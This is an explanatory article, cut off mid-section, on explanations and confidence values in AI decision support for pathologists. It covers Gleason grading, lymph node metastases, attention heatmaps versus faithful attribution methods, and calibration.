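# Explanations and confidence cues in AI decision support for pathologists

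## Reading slides with AI assistance: the tasks, the displays and the measures

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin slices of tissue. A laboratory cuts the tissue, mounts it on glass and colours it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue and most other structures pink. Many hospitals now scan the glass slides at high resolution, and their pathologists read the resulting whole-slide images on a screen. AI decision support is software that analyses the same images and marks suspicious tissue or proposes a diagnosis or a grade, while a pathologist still examines the slide and signs the report.

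For example, a urologist takes a needle core from the prostate of a man with a raised level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood marker of prostate disease. A scan of the core appears twice on the pathologist's screen, once plain and once with an overlay, meaning any colouring, outline or box that software draws on top of the image. Most of the cancerous glands have yellow outlines, and a small cluster has orange ones. A form beside the images lists the tool's findings: tumour present, 92% pattern 3, 8% pattern 4, Gleason score 3 + 4 = 7, grade group 2, confidence 80%. The pathologist zooms in on the orange cluster. If she agrees that those glands are poorly formed, she reports grade group 2. If she thinks they are well-formed glands that the blade cut at an angle, she reports grade group 1.

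The colours and the form follow the display that Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020) gave to a panel of 14 readers in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*. The confidence value is not part of that display, but some other tools include one.

### Grading prostate cancer

Gleason grading ranks prostate cancer by the architecture of its glands rather than the appearance of individual cells. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes the three patterns that pathologists still report on biopsies. Pattern 3 consists of separate, well-formed glands. In pattern 4, the glands are poorly formed, fused or cribriform, meaning sheets of tumour cells with several openings. Pattern 5 mostly lacks glands and grows as single cells, cords or solid fields, sometimes with dead tissue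 at the centre.

The Gleason score of a biopsy is the sum of its most common and second most common patterns. If a third, higher pattern is present, even in a small amount, it replaces the second most common one in the sum. A biopsy with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5 therefore scores 3 + 5 = 8. Pathologists then convert the score into one of five grade groups, which strongly influence treatment. The last column below follows the European guideline, *EAU-EANM-ESTRO-ESUR-ISUP-SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* (Cornford, Tilki and colleagues, 2026).

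| Grade group | Gleason score | Active surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 + 3 | Standard for low-risk disease |
| 2 | 3 + 4 | Selected patients only |
| 3 | 4 + 3 | Excluded |
| 4 | 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 5 + 3 | Not a candidate (high risk) |
| 5 | 4 + 5, 5 + 4, 5 + 5 | Not a candidate (high risk) |

Active surveillance means regular PSA tests, examinations and repeat biopsies in place of immediate surgery or radiotherapy. Men with grade group 1 disease have an extremely low risk of metastasis or death from the cancer, so some specialists ask whether it should be called cancer at all, as *Rethinking Gleason pattern quantification in predicting metastasis* (2025) recounts. Surveillance is no longer the default for grade group 2, but Cornford and colleagues make a weak recommendation for it in men who meet further conditions, such as less than 10% pattern 4 and few positive cores. The man in the example,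 with 8% pattern 4, might still qualify, though his doctors would have to weigh a somewhat higher risk of spread.

Browning, Colling and colleagues (2026) note that newer guidelines have made the distinction between grade groups 1 and 2 less critical. Their paper, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, is a prospective study of a commercial tool in three English hospitals. Of the three grade changes in the study that could have altered a patient's management, two crossed the boundary between groups 2 and 3.

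### Finding metastases in lymph nodes

The other heavily studied task is detection. When a surgeon removes lymph nodes near a tumour, the pathologist searches them for cancer cells that have spread and classifies any deposits by size. *Prognostic significance of isolated tumor cells and nodal tumor burden* (2026) gives the limits set by the American Joint Committee on Cancer. A macrometastasis measures more than 2 mm. A micrometastasis measures more than 0.2 mm and up to 2 mm, or contains more than 200 cells. Anything no larger than 0.2 mm, with no more than 200 cells, counts as isolated tumour cells. These categories come from breast cancer, but pathologists now also apply them to other tumours. *Low-Volume Metastases in Cervical Cancer* (2024) explains that macrometastases and micrometastases both make a patient node-positive (pN1) in staging, whereas isolated tumour cells leave the patient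 node-negative (pN0).

A macrometastasis is often obvious, but isolated tumour cells can look like the lymph node's normal cells. *Prognostic value of isolated tumor cells and micrometastasis of lymph nodes* (2024) shows a bladder cancer case in which the largest cluster measured 0.045 mm and looked on H&E like a few histiocytes, a type of immune cell. The cluster was clear with immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to colour cells that contain a particular protein. Here the protein was cytokeratin, which epithelial tumour cells contain and the node's own immune cells generally do not. Immunohistochemistry takes extra time and money, so laboratories have reason to want software that finds small deposits on H&E slides.

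### Four things a tool can display

Alongside the tissue, the screen may show the model's answer, an overlay of that answer, an explanation of it, or a confidence value. These are easy to confuse because three of the four can appear as colour on the slide.

In the prostate example, the answer is grade group 2, together with the percentages behind it. The yellow and orange outlines are an overlay of that answer. They show how Bulten and colleagues' system assigned tumour tissue to Gleason patterns, after an automatic clean-up that removes specks and gives each gland a single pattern. The outlines are valuable because they let the pathologist check the assignment gland by gland. The pathologist can also trace the grade back to the outlines, since the summary figures follow from them by simple arithmetic. On slides from an outside laboratory, for instance, any detected tumour made the biopsy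 malignant, and a secondary pattern counted once it reached 5% of the volume. However, the outlines do not show why the model coloured a particular gland orange and not yellow.

An explanation gives evidence of what led the AI to its answer. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, list the usual forms: heatmaps of the pixels that mattered most, relevance scores for named features such as mitoses (dividing cells), typical examples of a class, and counterfactuals (similar inputs that would have produced a different answer). Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish these from outputs a pathologist can inspect directly, such as a tumour map or a Gleason grade. They also caution that a heatmap shows which tissue is associated with a prediction but does not establish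 that the model used it for a sound reason.

Some displays are hard to classify as either an answer or an explanation. Paige Prostate, the tool in Browning and colleagues' study, flags each slide as suspicious or not suspicious and puts a crosshair on the one focus with the strongest statistical evidence of cancer. Its developers trained it on whole slides labelled from pathology reports. The flag is the answer, and the crosshair comes closer to an explanation than a gland outline does because it points to the tissue behind the flag. Most commercial lymph node tools produce heatmaps or highlighted regions, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic and Prognostic Support in Breast Cancer* (2026), but a heatmap that shows how likely each spot is to contain tumour is an answer rather than an explanation.

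A confidence value is a model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Papers disagree on whether to class such estimates as explanations. Plass and colleagues include uncertainty overlays among explanation methods, while Innani and colleagues assign formal uncertainty estimates to a separate field. The distinction is useful in practice because confidence values and explanations give the pathologist different information. The 80% in the example suggests how much to doubt grade group 2, but it doesn't identify any glands. A heatmap over the orange cluster would highlight specific glands without showing how often such calls are wrong. Calibration describes how well confidence values match actual accuracy, such as whether answers marked 80% are right 80% of the time.

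### What counts as the right answer

Researchers need a reference standard to score a pathologist or a model, but nobody has a perfect one for Gleason grades, because grading is a judgment about shapes on a continuum and no stain reveals the true grade. For *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025), groups of three pathologists annotated the same images. Most of their departures from the grades supplied with the images fell at the borders between patterns 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5. Disagreement over even a small area can change treatment. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders describe a biopsy with 96% pattern 3 and 4% ambiguous cords, which is grade group 2 with surveillance possible if the cords are read as pattern 4, but grade group 4 with active treatment if they are read as pattern 5. They call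 such cases part of daily practice.

Expert panels are the usual remedy. Three specialists in urological pathology independently graded every biopsy in Bulten and colleagues' main test set. Minor differences were settled by majority vote. Where disagreement remained, the specialist whose grade was furthest from the other two saw their scores, without names, and graded again. Any remaining disagreements were resolved in a meeting. For external validation, the team used cases graded by two dozen international experts. The experts had reached consensus on only about 50 of these cases, so the team measured each reader's agreement with each expert and averaged the results.

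Excluding the disputed cases would have been simpler, but it inflates the scores of the person or tool being tested. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (2023), an AI tool's agreement with pathologists on one set was 0.77 on the kappa scale explained below, and 0.90 on the cases where the pathologists had reached consensus.

Detection allows a firmer reference standard, since immunohistochemistry can confirm a deposit that the ordinary stain leaves in doubt. Live clinical studies often have to use a weaker one. Browning and colleagues compared Paige Prostate's flags with the final signed diagnosis, which the pathologist had reached after seeing those flags. They didn't use an expert panel because they wanted to avoid delaying reports. This reference is not independent of the tool, so it may make the tool look better than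 it is.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Two measures are enough for a yes-or-no question. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. At one hospital in Browning and colleagues' study, Paige Prostate flagged 267 of 269 cases with cancer or suspicious glands, a sensitivity of 99.3%, and left 60 of 67 benign cases unflagged, a specificity of 89.6%. These figures are for whole cases, each of which contains many slides. A false alarm on one slide can therefore cause a benign case to be flagged, while a missed slide may not change the result for the case if the tool flags another slide from the same patient.

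Grades need a measure that separates near misses from serious errors. Most grading studies use quadratically weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two sets of grades with the disagreement that chance would produce:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between paired grades, so a difference of one grade counts as 1 and a difference of two counts as 4. The chance term is what this average would be if one reader's grades were shuffled at random among the cases. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

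Suppose five biopsies have reference grade groups 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Reader A gets all of them right except the third, which she calls 4. Her observed disagreement is 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, the chance term is 4.2, and her kappa is 0.95. Reader B also gets only the third wrong, but he calls it 5. His observed disagreement is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, the chance term is 4.8, and his kappa is 0.83. Both readers grade 80% of the biopsies correctly.

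Kappas with different weights are not comparable. The international experts who graded Bulten and colleagues' external set agreed with each other at 0.819 with quadratic weights and at 0.677 with linear weights, based on the same grades. Quadratic kappa also penalizes every one-grade error equally, although confusing grade groups 2 and 3 can change a man's treatment and confusing 4 and 5 seldom does. Browning and colleagues did not require a second opinion when the pathologist and the tool differed only between groups 4 and 5.

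### Comparing reads with and without AI

A reader study has pathologists diagnose the same cases with and without a tool. If everyone reads without AI first, any improvement may come from practice or from remembering the slides. To address this, a crossover design has each pathologist read every case both ways, with AI used in half of the first reads. A washout period separates the two reads and is long enough for memories of the slides to fade. Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment*, randomised 20 general pathologists to two groups that graded the same 240 biopsies, one group with AI while the other worked without it. The groups swapped conditions after every ten cases, and at least four weeks passed before the second read.

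Bulten and colleagues always put the unassisted read first, with a gap of at least three months before the assisted read on the main set and two weeks on the outside set. They added 60 new biopsies to the assisted read to check for an effect of repetition. This check is weak because the panel never graded those 60 without AI. The team suggests randomising the order of the reads in future.

Clinical work rarely permits two reads weeks apart. In one phase of Browning and colleagues' study, the pathologist locked a diagnosis, then opened the AI output and could revise. The locked diagnosis was still not fully unassisted, because the pathologist knew the AI output would follow. One pathologist noticed a tiny focus, leaned towards calling it benign and considered ordering immunohistochemistry, but entered "benign", expecting the AI to flag the focus if it warranted the test. The AI flagged it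 and the final diagnosis was grade group 1 cancer, so the recorded diagnoses made it look as if the AI had corrected a miss.

### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Studies of these tools report on trust, reliance and diagnostic accuracy, which readers easily confuse. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the AI's advice. Diagnostic accuracy is how well the final diagnosis matches the reference standard. Reliance improves accuracy only when it is appropriate, which means that the pathologist accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice.

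Readers' opinions of the AI, their reported use of it and their measured performance can disagree. Eight of Bulten and colleagues' 14 readers did not expect the AI to have improved their grading, yet 11 said they had used its feedback, and the panel's agreement with the reference rose. By contrast, all eight pathologists who answered Browning and colleagues' survey were confident that, in most cases, a biopsy without a suspicious flag would prove benign, and they ranked this reassurance as the tool's most useful function. In the phase where they diagnosed first and saw the AI afterwards, between 77% and 83% of unflagged cases were benign. Nine of the 11 misses were small clusters of atypical glands, a category with no clear criteria, and the other two were cancers.

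## What heatmaps and attention overlays show about a model

Many models that classify whole slides do not produce gland outlines like those in the prostate example, because their developers had no record of where the tumour lay. Each training slide had only one label, such as cancer or no cancer. The usual overlay for such a model is an attention map, which colours each tile by the weight it received when the model combined all the tiles into one answer. The map is easy to produce because the model computes the weights anyway. However, the weights are only part of the calculation, and the rest can reverse their apparent meaning.

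### Training on slide labels alone

Outlining every tumour on thousands of slides takes a great deal of expert time, whereas the diagnosis for each slide is already in the pathology report. Multiple-instance learning makes do with the diagnosis. Developers cut a slide into K tiles and treat them as a bag with one label. In the classical version, the bag is positive if at least one tile is positive:

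Y = max(y₁, y₂, …, y_K)

Here Y is the slide's label, and yₖ is 1 if tile k contains cancer and 0 otherwise. The developers know Y but none of the tile labels.

Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, proposed the form that many pathology models now use. It has four steps:

1. An image network, the encoder, converts each tile into a list of numbers hₖ, called its features.
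2. A small second network gives each tile a raw score, sₖ = wᵀ tanh(V hₖ), where w and V hold values learned in training. A softmax then converts the raw scores into attention weights: aₖ = exp(sₖ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)]. The weights are all positive and add up to 1.
3. The model forms a weighted sum of the features, z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a_K h_K.
4. A classifier converts z into a score for the whole slide.

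During training, the computer compares the slide's score with its label and adjusts the classifier and the attention network to reduce the error. Many current systems leave the encoder unchanged because it has already learned from a very large collection of slides. No step compares an attention weight with the content of the tile, so the attention network learns to give tumour tiles high weights only to the extent that this makes the slide's score more accurate.

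A learned weighting has an advantage over a plain average, which would almost erase a small metastasis occupying 20 of 10,000 tiles. Ilse and colleagues also hoped that the weights would make the model interpretable. They wrote that a positive slide's high weights should ideally fall on its positive tiles, and a doctor could then receive regions of interest along with the diagnosis. They described attention as a proxy for tile-level scores.

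### A hot tile that counts against cancer

The gap between attention and evidence is easiest to see with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Writing the coefficients as c, the slide's score splits exactly into one term per tile:

score = c·z = a₁(c·h₁) + a₂(c·h₂) + … + a_K(c·h_K)

A tile's contribution is therefore its attention multiplied by its own score, c·hₖ. Take a slide with three tiles, where a positive total means cancer:

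| Tile | Attention | Tile's own score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −1 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | +3 | +0.9 |
| C | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Whole slide | 1.0 | | +0.5 |

The model's answer is cancer, but tile A, the hottest spot on the attention map, lowered the score. Without it, the weights of B and C would rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, and the score would rise from 0.5 to 2.75. Tile A might contain well-formed benign glands, which are informative but are evidence against cancer. A pathologist would naturally assume that tile A supported the answer, because the map shows only the attention weights, which set how much each tile counts. Whether a tile raises or lowers the score depends on the classifier, which the map leaves out.

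In *CAR-MIL*, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on artificial bags of handwritten digits, where the role of every item is known. A bag's class depended on whether it contained an 8, a 9, both or neither. A standard attention model classified the bags almost perfectly, and its weights identified the supporting digits well, scoring 86.8 out of 100. On a measure that averaged supporting and opposing evidence, the weights scored only 53.1. This comparison is somewhat harsh because it used low attention to represent opposing evidence, which attention isn't designed to do. The team then trained a second set of weights that had to stay close to the first but lead to a different prediction. When they used this second set to represent opposing evidence, the average score rose to 89.7.

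Real classifiers are often non-linear, so their scores can't be divided neatly by tile. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that tiles with low attention can then still contribute substantially. *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) notes that two tiles with moderate weights may also provide strong evidence together. *ReaMIL* (2026) adds that the highly attended tiles are not guaranteed to be enough to reproduce the prediction. An additive model, such as the one inside *SI-MIL* (2023), keeps the score divisible by tile because it scores each tile first and then sums the scores. Every tile's contribution is then available, as in the table above, but developers have to choose this design before training.

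The colour scale can also mislead. Software commonly stretches the attention weights on each slide so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A healthy slide whose weights ran only from 0.00009 to 0.00011 would still show the full range of colours, from coldest to hottest. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) shows maps scaled this way for slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. The maps of tumour-free slides always contained strong false-positive regions. When the researchers used the same model to derive a tumour probability for each tile, most of those regions were correctly negative.

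### Gradients, occlusion and relevance

Other heatmaps take the model's output into account. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) applied several of them to slide-level models, where each tile receives one value. The same ideas work on the pixels within a tile.

Grad-CAM belongs to the pixel level. It works on convolutional networks, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where in the image a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each grid, meaning how much the score would change if the values in the grid rose slightly. The average gradient becomes the grid's weight:

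αₘ = average over all positions of ∂(class score) ÷ ∂Aᵐ

heatmap = max(0, α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. Because the original grid is coarse, the enlarged map blurs fine detail, and colour can spill over the edge of a small deposit. Setting negative values to zero also removes evidence against the class. A refinement called Grad-CAM++ gives every position its own weight, which helps when an image contains several separate foci.

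Simple gradients have another weakness. They describe tiny changes around the current input, and when a model is already near certainty, a tiny change in even the decisive tissue may barely move the output. Integrated gradients address this by starting from a baseline, usually all zeros, and fading the real input in gradually. The method adds up the gradients along the way and multiplies the result by the feature's value x:

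attribution = x × ∫₀¹ [∂f(tX) ÷ ∂x] dt

In this formula, f is the model, X is the full set of features, and t runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real input). For a slide-level model, a tile's value is the sum of the values for its features. A different baseline can give a different map, and the inputs between the baseline and the real input do not correspond to real tissue.

Occlusion, the most direct approach, hides part of the input and measures how the output changes. On a slide, the software can drop a tile and subtract the new score from the old one. This gives −2.25 for tile A in the example, +1.07 for tile B and +0.17 for tile C, so the sign shows whether each tile raised or lowered the score. But occlusion can miss redundant evidence. If tumour fills hundreds of tiles, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although together they determine the output. A variant called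 Single runs the model on one tile at a time and uses the output as that tile's value, here −1, +3 and +2. This avoids the redundancy problem but misses evidence that depends on a combination of tiles. Hiding part of a tile also requires filling the gap, and Innani and colleagues warn that black or solid-colour patches resemble no tissue and distort the result.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the output score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

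Rᵢ = Σⱼ [qᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ qₖⱼ] × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer, and qᵢⱼ is what unit i in the layer below contributed to it. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. In the three-tile example, LRP returns the contributions in the table (−0.6, +0.9 and +0.2). But the developer has to choose a rule for each type of layer. The rule that Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues used for attention treats the attention weights as constants, so the map doesn't show why a tile received a high weight.

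Plass and colleagues note that the many techniques available often produce different maps of the same image, and that a map can mislead a user who does not know which technique produced it or where that technique fails.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a pathologist. If most of the cancer slides in a training set came from one hospital whose stain is slightly bluer, a model might learn to use the tint. A heatmap that then highlighted blue-tinted background would be faithful but implausible, and it would alert the developers to the flaw. If the heatmap highlighted the tumour instead, it would look plausible but hide the flaw, because it would not show what the model had used.

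Researchers often check only plausibility. For *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), pathologists reviewed the attention maps and confirmed that they were consistent with tumour-relevant regions. The paper rightly presents this as qualitative evidence, because agreement by eye cannot rule out the tint scenario. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues add that visual inspection is prone to confirmation bias, because experts may interpret a map to fit what they expect to see.

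A test of faithfulness needs no pathologist. The tester deletes tiles in the order of the heatmap and reruns the model on those that remain. With a faithful map, deleting the hottest tiles first should make the output drop quickly, and deleting the coldest first should leave it high for as long as possible. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues delete 1% of the tiles at a time, record the output after each step and calculate the area under the resulting curve. They do this in both orders and take the difference, known as the symmetric relevance gain:

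gain = area when deleting coldest first − area when deleting hottest first

For the three-tile slide, each sequence below starts with the full slide's score of 0.5 and ends with an empty slide, scored as 0. The area is the sum of the scores divided by three, the number of steps.

| Heatmap (hottest to coldest) | Deleting hottest first | Deleting coldest first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (A, B, C) | 0.5, 2.75, 2, 0 | 0.5, 0.33, −1, 0 | −1.8 |
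| Contribution (B, C, A) | 0.5, −0.57, −1, 0 | 0.5, 2.75, 3, 0 | +2.4 |

A random order would score zero on average, so the attention map does worse than chance on this slide. Deleting whole tiles also avoids the need to fill the deleted areas with something else, because a slide-level model accepts any number of tiles. The last steps are still somewhat artificial, since a slide reduced to 1% of its tissue differs from anything in the training set.

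### Sixty comparisons on whole slides

The benchmark in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* covers ten datasets. Four are for classification tasks: finding metastases in CAMELYON16, separating two types of lung cancer, predicting human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck cancer, and predicting TP53 mutations in lung cancer. Two are for regression tasks in breast cancer, where the model predicts either the activity of a gene or a score for defective DNA repair. The other four are for predicting survival in breast, brain, kidney and bowel cancer.

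Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues combined each dataset with two encoders and three ways of merging tiles, which gave 60 settings. The three ways were the attention model described above; a transformer, which lets tiles influence one another; and Mamba, which processes tiles as a sequence. In each setting, they compared six kinds of heatmap and a random ordering on slides the model had not seen in training, and ranked all seven from best to worst on each slide.

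Single had the best average rank, at 1.8, followed by LRP at 2.1 and integrated gradients at 2.8. The other three methods, attention, squared gradients, and gradient × input, averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and all three grouped with the random ordering in the pairwise comparisons. Gradient × input multiplies each feature by its gradient without the gradual fade-in. In one of the two settings the team describes in detail, a transformer predicting survival in kidney cancer, the attention map marked considerably different structures from Single and LRP.

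The study might have favoured the winning methods. Single calculates its values by running the model on very small sets of tiles, much as the faithfulness test runs it on shrinking sets. The team had also adapted LRP to slide-level models in earlier work. These possible advantages don't explain attention's poor result, because integrated gradients had neither and still ranked well ahead of it.

Nearly all the differences between the better and worse groups were statistically significant. The exceptions, which matter more for diagnostic tools, were some differences in two settings that both involved metastasis detection in CAMELYON16. The attention map and integrated gradients showed no significant difference there, once with the attention model and once with Mamba. The researchers suggest that simple methods come closer to sophisticated ones when the task is simple. The result is therefore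 strongest for predictions such as mutations and survival, and weaker for finding visible tumour. None of the ten tasks was Gleason grading.

The team also compared heatmaps with spatial transcriptomics, which measures gene activity at many points across a tissue section. They trained models on a gene's total activity in small regions of breast cancer slides, then checked whether the heatmaps showed where in the tissue the gene was active. For the gene FASN, Single and integrated gradients correlated with the measurements on all four slides, and LRP on three. On those three slides, the correlations for all three methods were between 0.54 and 0.78. Attention correlated less well for both genes tested. With four patients, this is a proof of concept, but it suggests that a faithful map can carry biological information that an attention map loses.

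A faithful map can also show that a model uses a questionable strategy. In the HPV task, the team examined the 10% of tiles with the highest LRP scores and grouped the positive slides by the cells in those tiles. In one group, the tiles contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide came from the tonsil. HPV-related cancers often arise there, so the model may have learned to recognise the site rather than the infection.

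### Grad-CAM++ and SHAP on lymph node tiles

Costa da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared pixel-level heatmaps for three convolutional networks that classify one small tile at a time by whether it has tumour at the centre. The tiles came from PatchCamelyon, a set of 220,026 tiles cut from the CAMELYON16 slides.

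Besides Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the study included LIME and SHAP. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. One version averages the results from three ways of dividing the image, and another uses square grids. SHAP uses a rule from game theory to assign each pixel its average effect over all the orders in which pixels could be added. The study used a faster approximation that measures these effects against 200 tumour-free tiles.

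The plausibility measure was the overlap between the heatmap's hot region and the area that annotators had marked as tumour, divided by the total area covered by either. For two regions of equal size, a value of 0.52 means that about two thirds of each overlaps the other. The main faithfulness measure was the average drop in the predicted probability of tumour as the software replaced the top-ranked pixels with the image's mean colour.

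| Method | Overlap with annotations (best network) | Average drop in probability (three networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with the annotations, while SHAP was the most faithful. The order of the first three methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because the study's statistics are hard to reconcile. Costa da Silva reports that the difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP was not significant (p = 0.12), yet the 95% confidence intervals, from 2,847 tiles, are far apart at 0.515–0.525 and 0.453–0.467. Another problem is that the faithfulness test fills in pixels with the mean colour, which doesn't look like tissue.

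On this evidence, Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for routine work, partly because it is much faster, and SHAP for research that needs maximum faithfulness. The recommendation for routine work relies on overlap with the annotations, which the study calculated only for tumour tiles that the network had classified correctly. The study therefore did not measure how plausible heatmaps look when the network is wrong, which is when a convincing heatmap could do the most harm. Costa da Silva also found that more accurate networks had heatmaps with better overlap, and took this as indirect evidence that they had learned relevant features, but the evidence is weak because the study compared only three networks.

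The good results for Grad-CAM++ do not conflict with the poor results for gradients in the whole-slide benchmark, because gradient heatmap methods vary widely in quality. The benchmark did not include Grad-CAM++, and the gradient maps that did badly in it were the two simplest kinds.

### Using an unfaithful map to find tumour

Defenders of attention maps can reply that a map doesn't have to be faithful to the model's calculation to help a pathologist find cancer. The pathologist can use it as a list of places to check, zooming in on the hot tiles and judging the tissue directly. If those tiles usually contain tumour, the map reduces searching. The right test for this use is how many tumour deposits the map marks and how many false marks it adds.

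Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference*, also regard attention as a useful way to rank candidate regions, but not as evidence that a high-attention tile differs from normal tissue. Their method finds the normal tiles that most resemble the high-attention tile, picks the most central of them and tests whether the distance between the two is larger than chance would produce. An ordinary test would give too many false alarms because the software has already searched the slide for an extreme tile. The new test corrects for this search, and it kept false alarms at the intended rate in simulations and on images of handwritten digits. A significant result indicates that the tissue is unusual, but does not show that the tile drove the slide's score.

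The argument that a heatmap is useful as a search aid fails once the pathologist uses the map to judge the model's answer. If the three-tile slide is flagged for cancer, the pathologist might open tile A, find benign glands and dismiss the flag as a false alarm when the tumour is in tile B. The pathologist can't treat a cold region as clear either, since tiles with low attention can contain tumour and influence the score. When the model predicts a mutation or survival time, the pathologist may have no visible target to check, so a map that does not reflect the model's calculation is of very little use.

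### Trying to refute an explanation

Even a faithful heatmap shows only which regions influenced the model's output. A tile could be hot because of its nuclei, the shape of its glands or the stain. Explanations built from named concepts, such as cribriform glands, are meant to identify the feature responsible. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, propose treating a heatmap as a measurement and reserving the word "explanation" for a plain-language statement that predicts what the model will do. Researchers can then look for cases that disprove the statement.

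Researchers tested the accepted explanation of a published model that estimates risk in bowel cancer. Earlier analyses suggested that disorganised tumour and invasion of fat raised the model's score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lowered it. The researchers built a slide viewer that recalculates the score as the user moves a small window across the tissue, to bring one extra feature into view at a time. The score rose as expected when fat mixed with tumour cells entered the window. But it also often rose when healthy glands entered, which contradicted the explanation. Immune cells raised the score in one example and coincided with low scores in many other places. These tests were informal, because a moving window changes more than one feature at once and the researchers chose the examples by hand, but they showed that the accepted explanation was incomplete.

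For a larger test, the team used GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2024. GPT-4o described each of 132 tiles, then used the description and a written explanation to predict whether the risk model's score was high or low. The detailed explanation gave an AUC of 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A nonsense rule about cows and camels scored 0.55, and a rule that reversed the effects of tumour and immune cells scored 0.38. On the 29 tiles with the most extreme risk scores, the detailed explanation reached 0.79. A one-line rule that tumour raises the score and immune cells lower it did about as well, with 0.62 on all tiles and 0.77 on the extreme ones. The extra detail may add little, or predicting only high or low may be too coarse a test to show its value.

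## Model confidence for slides and regions

Besides a heatmap, the screen may show a confidence value. Interfaces use "confidence" for several different quantities, so the meaning of 80% depends on which one is shown.

The most common confidence measure is a class probability. A classifier produces one raw score per class, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a biopsy gets 0.80 for grade group 2 and 0.15 for grade group 3, the interface may show only "confidence 80%". This number takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier already produces the scores to choose an answer.

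Other tools estimate the model's uncertainty. Developers train several versions of a model, or run one version repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, and measure how much the outputs vary. A tool can also measure how far a case lies from the training data. A large distance may be a good reason to distrust the tool on that slide, but the distance is not a probability that the grade is correct.

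Confidence labels can also come from hand-written rules. *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (2020) describes a rule in the research tool Impetus that sorts slides into high, mid and low confidence. A slide needs more than 200 positive tiles to be rated high, so a clean benign slide or one with a single tiny deposit never gets that rating. The label therefore partly reflects the amount of tumour.

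### Calibration

Suppose a model gives 100 regions a cancer probability of 0.9. If the model is well calibrated, about 90 of them contain cancer. If only 80 do, the model is overconfident by ten percentage points. Researchers usually summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, compare each bin's average probability with the observed share of cancer, and weight the gaps by the number of cases:

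ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × |observed share − stated probability|

Suppose the same model also gives 300 regions a probability of 0.2, and 60 of them contain cancer. The predicted probability matches the observed rate for these regions, so only the 100 high-scoring regions add to the ECE, which is (100 ÷ 400) × 0.1 = 0.025. Their gap is four times as large as this average, and they are the regions where a pathologist is most likely to act on the model's probability.

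A model can rank cases almost perfectly and still be badly calibrated. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, so it depends only on the order of the scores and would not change if every probability were halved. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, tested a grading model called GleasonAI on 10,366 biopsy cores from 1,028 Swedish patients. The AUC for cancer detection was 0.990 and 0.980 in the two patient groups, yet the model systematically overestimated the probability of cancer, especially at the high end. The team attributes this to a design that favours sensitivity, and points out that the grades do not depend on this probability being well calibrated. However, an interface that displayed the probability as a confidence value would still mislead pathologists.

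The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With two classes and a raw score s:

probability = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−s ÷ T)]

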